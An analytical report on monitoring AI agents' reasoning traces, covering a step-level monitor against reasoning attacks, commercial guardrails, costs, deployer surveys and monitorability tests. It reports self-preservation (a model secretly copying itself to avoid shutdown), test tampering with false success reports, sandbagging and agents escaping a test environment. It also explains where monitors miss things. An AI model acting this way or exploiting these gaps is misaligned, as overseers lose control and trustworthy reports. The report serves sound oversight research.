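Each attack produced a recognisable pattern of errors. Under BadChain, 61 percent of the errors were departures from the goal, and under Deadlock, 70 percent were loops. Both kinds were almost absent from the harder set of normal maths problems, where most errors were bad logic or arithmetic. Wang and colleagues therefore treat loops and departures from the goal as strong signs of an attack. This may not hold for agents, which can get stuck in loops without an attacker, for instance when a tool keeps returning the same error.

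The monitor works as follows:

1. It cuts the trace into steps wherever the target model leaves a blank line.
2. After each step, it sends the judging model the original problem, all the earlier steps and the new one.
3. The judging model returns a verdict. If it finds an error, it names the type, gives its confidence, quotes the faulty passage and explains the problem.
4. Any error triggers an interrupt that stops the target model.

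The instructions also tell the judging model to flag only what the target model presents as a conclusion, and to ignore guesses and questions such as "Maybe X is true".

Wang and colleagues measured how often the monitor found the exact step where a chain first went wrong in their main test. The table shows the percentages for the strongest judging model and for gpt-oss-20b, which a deployer could run itself.

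| Error | What goes wrong | Gemini-3-Flash | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model answers a different question | 94 | 82 |
| Missing constraint | It ignores a stated condition | 42 | 50 |
| Symbol mapping | It translates words into the wrong formula | 76 | 66 |
| Logical fallacy | A step doesn't follow | 100 | 90 |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic is wrong | 92 | 90 |
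| Inconsistency | Two steps contradict each other | 96 | 90 |
| Reasoning loop | It repeats itself without progress | 94 | 98 |
| Goal deviation | It drifts away from the task | 98 | 92 |
| Premature conclusion | It answers without the necessary steps | 92 | 94 |
| All errors | | 87 | 84 |

The paper describes the test set as 450 chains, with 50 from each of six datasets, but that adds up to only 300. The scores are consistent with 50 chains for each of the nine error types, which would total 450.

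Missing constraints are by far the hardest errors to find, probably because a tool has to detect something that isn't in the trace. A deployer might care about them more than about any other error, since instructions such as "don't email the client" and "stay under £500" are constraints.

Telling the judging model what to look for made a large difference. Gemini-3-Flash found 94 percent of the loops when it was given the list of error types, but 2 percent without it. The overall gain was 24 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash but only 5 for gpt-oss-20b. A company writing its own policy should probably name the behaviours it worries about and test the wording on the model it plans to use.

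The monitor using Gemini-3-Flash raised false alarms on two of 193 error-free chains (1.04 percent), and a specialised maths-checking model raised them on seven. These counts are too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. All the chains were also solutions to maths problems, where a step is usually right or wrong. An agent's decision to skip a file or try another tool may look odd and still be reasonable.

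Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor against live attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge. BadChain made DeepSeek-V3.2 give a wrong answer in 78 percent of attempts without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor cut the success rate of the preemptive answer attack from 30 percent to 3 percent. These figures measure wrong answers prevented. When the monitor stops a run, the user still has no right answer.

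Stopping a run also saves computing time if the attack was meant to waste it. Under the Deadlock attack, one small DeepSeek model spent over 428 seconds on a problem without the monitor and less than 4 with it. But the monitor relies on blank lines to split the trace into steps. Another model fell into a loop without writing any blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. It detected the loop but ran out of space while quoting it, and the run took 50 seconds with the monitor instead of 42 without it. Splitting the trace after a fixed number of tokens would avoid this.

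Two claims in the paper need more support. Wang and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, but they measured it only during attacks, when the monitor often ends the run early. Normal runs, which make up most of a deployer's traffic, continue to completion. In the abstract, they also describe the monitor as resilient to attackers who adapt to it, but when discussing limitations they leave that question to further research.

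### Agents that depart from the user's goal

Several products check whether an agent is still doing what its user asked. Most of them judge its actions, and don't need its reasoning.

The security company Lakera sells a detector that examines each tool call before it runs. According to Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense*, the detector flags a call only if it would leak data, widen access or destroy something, and nothing in the user's request or the developer's instructions justifies it. Instructions in a tool's output never count as justification, because an attacker could have put them there. If a customer asks about an order and the agent tries to send customer records to an outside address, the detector flags the call. If the agent instead loads a branding theme, the detector allows the call because it is harmless, even though it is off-topic.

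The detector is in beta, and Lakera advises customers to log its findings for a while before letting it block anything. Lakera says its guardrails have a false positive rate below 0.5 percent for typical customers after tuning, but it gives no figure for how many dangerous calls they miss.

Microsoft's Task Adherence does a similar job for agents on Azure, the company's cloud service. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks how much annual leave she has left, and the agent prepares to submit a leave request. Task Adherence reports the mismatch, and the deployer's software can then stop the tool call or ask a person. Task Adherence also looks for answers that don't match the user's request.

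Both tools would probably fail to flag the billing agent, because editing a test doesn't leak data, widen access or destroy anything, and it fits a request to repair a program. Only the trace reveals the problem. When an agent exports customer records, the tool call itself is enough evidence, so a monitor that ignores the trace would still work if the next model reasoned in numbers.

AlignmentCheck, a component of Meta's open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall, uses a language model to check an agent's reasoning trace and actions and judge whether the agent is still working towards the user's goal. It is mainly meant to catch agents that have started to follow instructions planted in a web page or a tool's output.

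### What the main products do with reasoning

Product documentation is a better guide than marketing to whether a guardrail reads traces, but it often leaves the question open.

| Product | What it checks | Reasoning traces | What the documentation leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Prompts and answers | Excludes them | Whether a deployer can submit a trace separately as plain text |
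| Azure guardrails | Prompts and answers; for agents, also tool calls and results | No mention | Whether "output" includes a separate reasoning field |
| Azure Task Adherence | Tool calls and answers, against the user's request | No field for them | Whether a deployer can add them to the message text |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Whatever the deployer sets up | Available to checks that the deployer writes | How accurate such checks are |
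| Lakera Guard | Prompts, answers, tool definitions, calls and results | No mention | Whether a deployer can send reasoning as part of the answer |

Amazon's position is the clearest, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* specifies that the filters cover model responses "excluding reasoning content blocks". So a company could switch on every filter and still receive unchecked reasoning. It could probably check the trace by sending it to the same filters in a second request, since AWS's *apply-guardrail* describes a command that checks any text a customer supplies. This would not work for the encrypted reasoning blocks that some models on Bedrock return.

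Microsoft's documentation is less clear about whether Azure's filters read the reasoning. It defines output as the final completion returned to the user, which suggests that the filters skip the reasoning. The instructions for using DeepSeek-R1 state that inputs and outputs pass through the filters, but don't specify which of these includes the reasoning. In Microsoft's Python example, the reasoning arrives in its own field, while in the JavaScript example it arrives inside the answer, between "think" tags, where a filter on answers would presumably read it. Two customers using the same model could therefore have different protection depending on how they connect to it. A customer could test whether the filters read the reasoning by blocklisting a harmless word and getting the model to use it only in its reasoning.

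*DeepSeek R1 0528*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for an updated version of R1, warns that the reasoning may be more harmful than the answer and suggests that customers consider suppressing it in production. A developer can hide the reasoning from users and still monitor it, but if they follow the advice by deleting the reasoning field, a monitor will have nothing to read.

NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* for an older version of NeMo Guardrails showed developers how to remove reasoning traces because they could set off the filters on safe answers. The more recent *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* explains how to inspect them. The software extracts the reasoning and stores it in a variable called `bot_thinking`, which the deployer's own checks can read before the answer goes out.

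One of NVIDIA's sample checks blocks the answer if the reasoning contains "confidential" or "internal only". It would block a model that reasoned "this file is confidential, so I mustn't share it", but miss one that planned to leak the file without using either phrase. Another example, much closer to a real trace monitor, sends both the reasoning and the answer to a second language model with a written company policy. NVIDIA warns that none of the examples are ready for production.

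Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* documentation lists every part of a conversation that its service can screen, including tool descriptions, but has no entry for the reasoning trace. A customer could presumably paste the trace into the answer field, but the detectors might then flag an idea that the model had considered and dropped.

Of these products, only NeMo Guardrails has a documented way to check reasoning, and deployers have to build the check themselves. A company that buys a standard guardrail and assumes it covers the whole output may therefore have no trace monitor.

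### What monitoring costs

Suppose an agent writes 20,000 reasoning tokens per task and completes 100,000 tasks a month. The prices in this example are round and hypothetical, since real ones vary by provider and change often. At $2 per million output tokens, the agent's reasoning costs $4,000 a month. A smaller monitoring model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Each check includes 1,000 tokens of instructions and produces a 100-token verdict.

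| Method | Input tokens per monitored task | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 5% sample of traces, once each | 21,000 | $11 |
| Read every trace once | 21,000 | $214 |
| Check every trace after each 2,000 tokens | 120,000 | $1,240 |
| Check every trace after each 200 tokens | 1,110,000 | $11,500 |

Reading every trace once adds about 5 percent to the cost of the reasoning. Checking each trace in small steps costs nearly three times as much as the reasoning itself, because a monitor like the one Wang and colleagues built rereads all the earlier steps with each new one. With 100 steps of 200 tokens each, the monitor reads the first step 100 times, the second 99 times and so on, for a total of 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,010,000 tokens of reasoning, plus the instructions.

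Actual costs could be much lower or higher than these figures. Many providers charge less for text that a model has just processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the cost of the most expensive method would fall to about $1,700. A monitoring model that reasons before each verdict would cost more, since it would write far more than 100 tokens.

Human time is likely to cost more than computing. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of tasks, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a month. Reading them at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or over $3,300 at $40 an hour. At 15.77 percent, the best guardrail model's rate on traces in the TRACE benchmark, it would take more than 1,300 hours. A company that can't afford that has to raise the threshold and miss more problems, or have another model sort the alerts first.

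A 5 percent sample reduces both costs by 95 percent, but it also misses 95 percent of one-off incidents, even with a perfect monitor. Sampling is better at catching repeated behavior. If an agent repeatedly hides failed tests, a 5 percent sample has about a 50 percent chance of including at least one case after 14 cases, and a 95 percent chance after 59. Sampling can therefore reveal that a new model has a bad habit, but dozens of customers may have received false reports by then.

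At these prices, saving about $200 a month is a weak reason to leave 95 percent of traces unread. Sampling makes more sense for human review. The monitor could read everything, and people could check every alert from tasks that involve money or customer data and a random share of the rest.

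## How many deployers monitor traces

There is good data on how much companies use open-weight models, less precise data on logging, and very little on how many deployers run a monitor that reads reasoning. The most useful survey suggests that at most roughly 45 percent of organisations with agents in production run such a monitor, and the true figure is probably much lower.

### Tokens, spending and companies

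By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens on the intermediary OpenRouter, counting prompts, answers and reasoning. This figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed metadata from billions of requests. The models' share held up after the first weeks of each big release, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign of real production use.

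Later OpenRouter figures are higher but harder to interpret. According to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, Chinese models handled nearly two-thirds of the platform's tokens in July 2026. This isn't an open-weight share, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, come from elsewhere. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* comes closer, with about 45 percent for three Chinese developers of open models in late February 2026. (The 61 percent in its headline covers only the ten most popular models.)

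Free offers can also shift the numbers from week to week. In *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, the Japanese editor 一色 lists two free models in OpenRouter's top ten for early September 2026. The article also mentions reports that another free model, from an anonymous developer, had reached first place within days of its release in late August.

The web hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, where open-weight models' share depends heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, open-weight models processed 56 percent of the service's tokens in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, but accounted for only 14 percent of spending. The average closed-model token therefore cost about eight times as much as the average open-weight one. Neither percentage measures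 the share of companies using open-weight models, since one busy coding agent can use more tokens than hundreds of small customers.

Surveys of large companies find much less use of open-weight models. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that closed models handled 87 percent of enterprise workloads in mid-2025, which leaves 13 percent for open ones. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

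*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI. Over a third preferred closed models. That doesn't show how many use open-weight models, because a company can prefer closed models and still run both kinds, and 81 percent were using or testing at least three model families. The survey also left out startups, which Wang, Kahl and Xu describe as frequent users of fine-tuned open models.

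*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use. Three of the teams used open models. Their reasons included the cost of high-volume work and rules against sharing sensitive data. One team had fine-tuned a model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on graphics processors the company already owned. The 20 teams weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, three out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of teams using open models anywhere from 3 to 38 percent.

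These figures can all be right, because a few startups and automated jobs could account for most of the tokens while the typical large company uses open-weight models for little or none of its work.

### What surveys of agent builders measured

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is the survey that comes closest to measuring how many deployers monitor traces. It had 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. Sixty-three percent of respondents worked in technology, and about half were at companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain sells an observability tool and ran the survey publicly, so its own users may be overrepresented. The report describes the practices but omits the wording of the questions.

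| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation, on prepared test cases | 52.4% | No figure |
| Online evaluation, on live use | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

The first two rows measure logging, and even a detailed log may lack the reasoning if a connector drops it. More than two-thirds of respondents also used OpenAI's GPT models, and deployers usually can't save raw reasoning from the closed GPT models because they don't receive it.

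Of the practices in the survey, online evaluation is the closest to continuous monitoring, because it checks an agent's work while people are using the agent. But most of these checks probably measure quality. A company might have a language model score whether each customer-service reply is accurate and follows its guidelines, without showing that model the agent's reasoning. If the billing agent from the first section reported that it had fixed the rounding error, such a check could give the report the top score.

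Among LangChain's respondents who evaluate their agents, 59.8 percent use human review and 53.3 percent use a language model as a judge. Neither figure shows what the reviewers or judges read.

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 74 percent of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. According to the interviews, people typically checked the agent's output. One team's agent helps clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approvals. A clinician who reads the finished request may notice a wrong diagnosis, but is less likely to notice that the agent found a conflicting test result and left it out.

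In the same survey, 68 percent of the agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in, so some companies may feel little need for a trace monitor. The delay a monitor would add is a less convincing reason to go without one. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which would leave time for a monitor to read the reasoning before an important tool call.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, rather than from a developer questionnaire. Developers had a chance to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

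Ten of the products showed users the agent's chain of thought with detailed records of its actions, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. These counts cover what customers can see, so they don't measure how many customers read the reasoning or how many developers monitor it, including reasoning hidden from customers. Nearly all the agents also ran on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

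Other surveys by software vendors measure related practices. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that 63 percent of enterprises planned to improve observability and evaluation within a year, though they may not have done so. In a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace, 44 percent of respondents manually reviewed the communication between their agents. Those messages may include some reasoning, but an agent can send another agent only its conclusion.

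At least some companies store records and never look at them. Ding (2026), in *LangChain Tackles AI Agent Observability Gap With New Insights Tool*, quotes Dev Shah, who had spoken to teams that recorded more than 100,000 traces a day and did "literally nothing" with them. These were records of whole runs, and the article promotes a product that would analyse them, so the quotation is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Still, reviewing that many traces by hand would be difficult, since at one minute each, 100,000 traces would take more than 200 people an eight-hour day.

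LangChain, Pan and Staufer all collected their data in 2025, before the sharp rise in open-weight use on Vercel's service. Companies that adopted these models in 2026 may have different habits from the companies surveyed, especially if they switched mainly to save money.

### What hosting providers' terms can show

A single hosting provider could in principle monitor the agents of thousands of customers. Its terms of service may not reveal whether it does.

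A provider that promises never to store prompts or outputs can't look up last month's traces, and its staff will struggle to investigate a suspicious case. But it can still run a classifier on the text while the request is in memory and keep only the result. A promise not to train on customers' data restricts monitoring even less, because it limits neither storage nor scanning.

A clause that allows a provider to scan for abuse doesn't prove that the provider does so. Abuse may also mean only harmful requests from customers. A provider could look for those in the prompts alone and ignore an agent that lies to an innocent customer.

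OpenRouter already scans some text without storing it. Aubakirova and colleagues describe how it sorts about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses into topics such as programming and role-play. It classifies text only from customers who have agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier processes text in memory, uses at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and outputs only totals for each topic.

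This classifier doesn't check for misbehaviour or process the reasoning. A provider could build a similar monitor for traces, but it would need a much larger sample. At a sampling rate of 0.25 percent, an agent would have to hide failed tests 277 times for the sample to have an even chance of including at least one case.

OpenRouter customers may also need to check several providers' terms. As 一色 points out, OpenRouter by default chooses a provider for each request based on factors such as price and availability, so one model's traffic can go to different companies. Some of these companies might scan outputs while others don't.

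A customer who wants a clear answer can choose a fixed provider and ask whether it scans outputs and whether those include the reasoning field. The customer can also ask what the provider keeps after a flag and whether it would alert them. Otherwise, the provider might use scans to protect itself from abusive customers without ever telling an honest customer that its agent had gone wrong.

### Named companies

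Surveys rarely identify the companies behind their figures. LangChain publishes only totals, and Pan and colleagues anonymized their 20 case studies. News reports name some companies that use open-weight models, but tend to focus on price. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions.

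The move probably also gave Lindy full reasoning traces instead of summaries. The Decoder's account doesn't cover whether Lindy stores the traces or runs a monitor on them, so Lindy is documented as using an open-weight model but not as monitoring its traces.

The AI Agent Index does name the products it covers, but a reader could easily mistake a safety tool in one entry for a trace monitor. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, protects its Breeze agents with Purple Llama, Meta's collection of open-source safety tools. One of these tools, AlignmentCheck, reads reasoning traces, but others read only prompts and answers, and the index doesn't specify which ones HubSpot uses. In any case, Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so it isn't an example of monitoring an open-weight model.

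Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, was one of the two companies in the Index with the least public safety information. Staufer and colleagues found information on only one of eight safety topics. A lack of public information is poor evidence that a company doesn't monitor its agents, since describing a monitor publicly could help attackers avoid it and might worry customers about their privacy.

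OpenAI has published far more about how it monitors its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. According to Business Today's *How OpenAI is monitoring its advanced AI models*, probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding agent, Codex. When OpenAI replayed records of its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a live incident in September, it took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model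 that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These figures all come from OpenAI, and the replay tested the system on an attack its designers already knew about. Even so, they show that a company can monitor reasoning continuously and at scale. But OpenAI controls the models and their training, and employs people to respond to alerts at short notice. A small company that rents DeepSeek through an API can copy the reviewer model fairly cheaply, but it can't probe the model's internal activity and may have nobody to respond to alerts at night.

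### Why the survey shares don't multiply

Multiplying the published figures gives about 13 percent, but that number doesn't describe any group of companies because the figures measure different things. Open-weight models handled 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August 2026, which is a share of one platform's text. The other two figures are shares of respondents to LangChain's survey in late 2025, when 62 percent traced individual steps and 37.3 percent ran online evaluations.

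Some sources also cover only companies that already follow the practice being measured. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, for example, uses data that customers' AI applications send to Datadog's monitoring service. That data can show which models those customers use, but not what share of all companies log their model calls.

Multiplying the figures would be wrong even if they all came from the same companies, because it assumes the practices are independent. In LangChain's results they seem to go together, since organisations with agents in production are more likely both to trace individual steps and to run online evaluations. A company with enough engineers to do one can probably do the other.

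Companies that use open-weight models could be either more or less likely than others to monitor their models. Pan and colleagues found that regulation is one reason to choose an open model, and Cleanlab found that 42 percent of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16 percent of unregulated ones. Regulated companies might therefore be unusually likely to use open-weight models and to monitor them. But a startup that chose DeepSeek because it was cheap may be unusually reluctant to pay for a monitor. The usage data don't show which kind of company is more common.

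In LangChain's survey, 71.5 percent of respondents with agents in production trace individual steps and 44.8 percent run online evaluations. Those shares add up to 116.3 percent, so at least 16.3 percent of these respondents must do both. At most 44.8 percent do both, because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller group. If the two practices were independent, the overlap would be about 32 percent, but these two figures are consistent with any share between the bounds.

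This range covers organisations that have detailed records and also check live use. Its upper end is a ceiling for trace monitoring only if every company with a trace monitor would have reported it as online evaluation. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a security team might run the monitor without the knowledge of the engineer who answered the survey. The lower end doesn't set a minimum for trace monitoring, because these companies' live checks may not read reasoning at all. If the assumption holds, the survey is compatible with any share from zero to about 45 percent. The survey also combines users of open and closed models, so the share among users of open-weight models alone could be higher or lower.

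### Logged, read or monitored

There is strong evidence that companies log what their agents do. LangChain's 89 percent may be too high for companies in general, but an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the whole figure. The evidence that companies log reasoning traces is only moderate. Many deployers probably store some reasoning, if only briefly, because of pass-back and the default settings of popular logging tools. The surveys don't measure how many do, or how many lose it through a connector or a setting.

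The evidence that engineers read traces when something breaks is moderate but indirect. Debugging is a main purpose of step-level tracing, which 62 percent of LangChain's respondents have, and an engineer who opens a failed run will probably read the reasoning if the log contains it. But Shah describes teams that keep records and do nothing with them. And if an agent hides its failure, engineers may have no reason to look.

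The evidence that deployers monitor traces continuously is weak. OpenAI documents the practice for its own models, but this doesn't show what a typical deployer of an open-weight model does. For those deployers, the evidence consists of tools that could monitor traces and a survey category, online evaluation, that might include such monitoring. Some of them probably run trace monitors, since having a small model read each trace once costs little. Any percentage would be a guess until someone surveys deployers directly about whether software reads the reasoning and what happens after it flags a trace.

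## How reliable a monitor is on open-weight traces

Deployers need to know how many bad runs a trace monitor will catch and how many false alarms it will raise. Published tests suggest that the traces of open-weight models, which are nearly always readable on hard problems, give a capable monitor a lot of useful information. Monitors do badly when a model changes its answer to please the user. When misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor's alerts will be mostly false.

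### Three ways to test a trace

Much of the evidence comes from tests introduced in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to predict something about the first model's behaviour. The 13 tests fall into three groups.

Intervention tests change one thing in the task and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. For example, the purchasing agent from the first section chose Supplier B only when it had seen a stray note about the finance director's preference. A monitor passes if it can work out from the trace that the note caused the choice.

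Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a physics question that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the result that the testers can check. For instance, if a coding task is impossible and the code passes its tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them, as the billing agent did. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) uses a question that refers to a chart the testers have removed. The monitor reads the trace without the final answer and predicts whether the model will admit that the chart is missing or make something up.

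### How the score works

OpenAI's metric is called g-mean². In its basic form, given in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), it multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is zero, and one that flags nothing scores 0 because its sensitivity is zero. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

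Intervention tests need a correction, because the model might have behaved the same way without the intervention. Suppose the purchasing agent picks B in 80 percent of runs with the note and 20 percent without it. The note then accounts for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, or 75 percent of the choices of B. It would be unfair to expect the monitor to blame the note every time. The formula in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share of these runs that the monitor flags by the share that the note explains:

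sensitivity = flagged share ÷ ((0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80)

If the monitor attributes the choice to the note in 60 percent of the runs where the agent picked B, its sensitivity is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The formula caps sensitivity at 1. In intervention tests, specificity is the geometric mean of two separate rates, according to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026). If both rates are 0.90, specificity is also 0.90, and the final score is sensitivity times specificity, or 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

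Random variation can distort this score. If a note has no effect, the agent will still pick B slightly more often with the note in about half of all experiments, and the monitor will lose points for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, added a filter for this. They run each version of a problem 30 times and use 18 of those runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to be real. They calculate the score from the other 12, so that a lucky result in the first group can't inflate it. A problem would stay in if the agent picked B in 14 of 18 runs with the note and 4 of 18 without it, but would be dropped if those counts were 10 and 8.

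The filter changed one of OpenAI's findings. On a test for sandbagging (deliberately answering badly to hide an ability), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. With the filter, too few problems showed a real effect for OpenAI to report a score, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and there was little for the monitor to detect.

### Results for open-weight models

OpenAI compared its own models with three others that show their full traces, two of which were open-weight: Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. It found that monitors could usually predict the behaviour of leading reasoning models from their traces. Monitors nearly always did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and answers.

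The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, gives more detailed results. It compares two open-weight models of similar size, Reflection's Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash.

| What the monitor looks for | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Solves a problem using known steps | Both models score about the same |
| Task gaming | Uses a planted answer as a shortcut | About the same if the answer is encoded; otherwise Beam scores higher, with wide margins of error |
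| Deference | Uses a planted answer that an authority supposedly endorsed | About 0.90 for Beam and 0.5 to 0.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Conformity | Changes a moral judgement to agree with the user | Both score low |
| Sandbagging | Answers wrongly to avoid deletion | The monitor detects it accurately in Beam; GLM-5.3-Flash did it too rarely to score |

The gap on deference is large enough to matter to a deployer. If specificity were close to 1, a score of 0.5 would mean the monitor missed about half the cases. A company that switches from one open-weight model to another of the same size can't assume its monitor will still work as well.

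The low scores on conformity are part of a wider pattern. OpenAI found very low monitorability for its own models on Scruples, a test in which the user pushes the model towards a moral judgement, and Van Deventer and colleagues found scores near the bottom of the scale across most of their twelve models. A model can probably drift towards the user's opinion without needing to write down any reasoning. If a manager tells an assistant that a supplier's late delivery was clearly a breach of contract, asks for its view, and the assistant agrees, a monitor would struggle to tell whether it was responding to the contract or to the manager's opinion.

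Reflection also tested how Beam behaves when it has a chance to weaken human control over it. In one scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish a job. It often began copying itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish, and it never disclosed this. But it typically acknowledged in its reasoning beforehand that the export wasn't allowed. A log of its actions would also show the copying, but the trace shows that Beam knew it was breaking a rule, which would help a reviewer tell the incident from an ordinary backup.

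These results may overstate how well the monitors that deployers can afford would perform. Reflection used a frontier model as its monitor, and OpenAI found that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors. The test monitors also receive context about the specific task, whereas a company's monitor has to look for many problems at once and may never have received the stray note.

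### Longer traces and larger models

OpenAI found that a model's monitorability tends to rise as it reasons for longer. A longer trace has more room for the facts a monitor needs. Reflection compared Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths so that neither model had an advantage from writing more.

Shorter traces are not always harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary Gemma model with a version that drafts whole blocks of text at once. The block-writing version produced shorter traces in every monitorability test but was about as monitorable. The choice of tests may explain part of this, because the model's reasoning ran over many blocks, which it still wrote in order.

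Larger models can do more of a problem without writing out their reasoning. To measure this effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and its trace was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra compute or slightly worse results that come with choosing the small model.

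Open-weight deployers can make this trade easily, since many developers publish several sizes of the same model. But OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The ability tests covered only maths, science and coding. A deployer would need to try both options on its own tasks and check that the slower model still answers in time.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability at the scale OpenAI studied. Monitorability rose early in two large training runs and then stayed roughly level. Two runs at one company don't rule out a decline under heavier training or a different recipe, and developers of open-weight models use their own recipes.

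### Whether the text is readable

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The table gives the average scores for open-weight models as percentages of the maximum.

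| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

The traces that lost marks for legibility were mostly repetitive or convoluted, and none scored below 2 out of 4. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched into Chinese regardless of the user's language, which counts against legibility because the user might not be able to read it. A multilingual monitor could still read the Chinese passages, but a keyword filter with only English terms would miss them.

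Incomplete traces are a greater concern. Some of gpt-oss-120b's traces never mentioned or supported the final answer, and some of DeepSeek-R1's left out most of the necessary calculations.

Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to difficult benchmark questions, because they wanted problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. The scores are therefore weak evidence about easy tasks, failed ones or agent runs with hundreds of tool calls. The grader is also a language model, so it may be able to follow text that would confuse a person, although it did give lower scores to deliberately scrambled traces.

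### Hints that the trace leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 looks much worse in tests of whether a model's reasoning trace mentions what influenced its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When R1 used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 39 percent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment on R1 and got 74.8 percent instead of 39 percent. It offers three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the version of R1 available through OpenRouter may have changed, and its judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement. R1's rate therefore varies between experiments, but even at the higher figure, about one in four influenced answers came with no mention of the hint.

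The January 2025 paper *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that reasoning models describe the cues that influenced them significantly more often than older models that don't reason before answering.

R1 can score 98 percent for coverage and 39 percent for mentioning hints because the coverage test used problems that call for written steps, while copying a hint takes almost no work. Whether R1 mentions a hint therefore depends on its propensity to write its reasoning down. A company monitoring everyday agents mostly relies on the same propensity.

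A trace can still reveal that the model used a hint, even if it never mentions the hint. Suppose a hint points to option C. The model might calculate B, say it must have made a mistake, and rework the numbers until it gets C. A strict test of faithfulness would count this as a failure because the model never mentions the hint, but a monitor that knew about the hint would have good reason to flag the trace.

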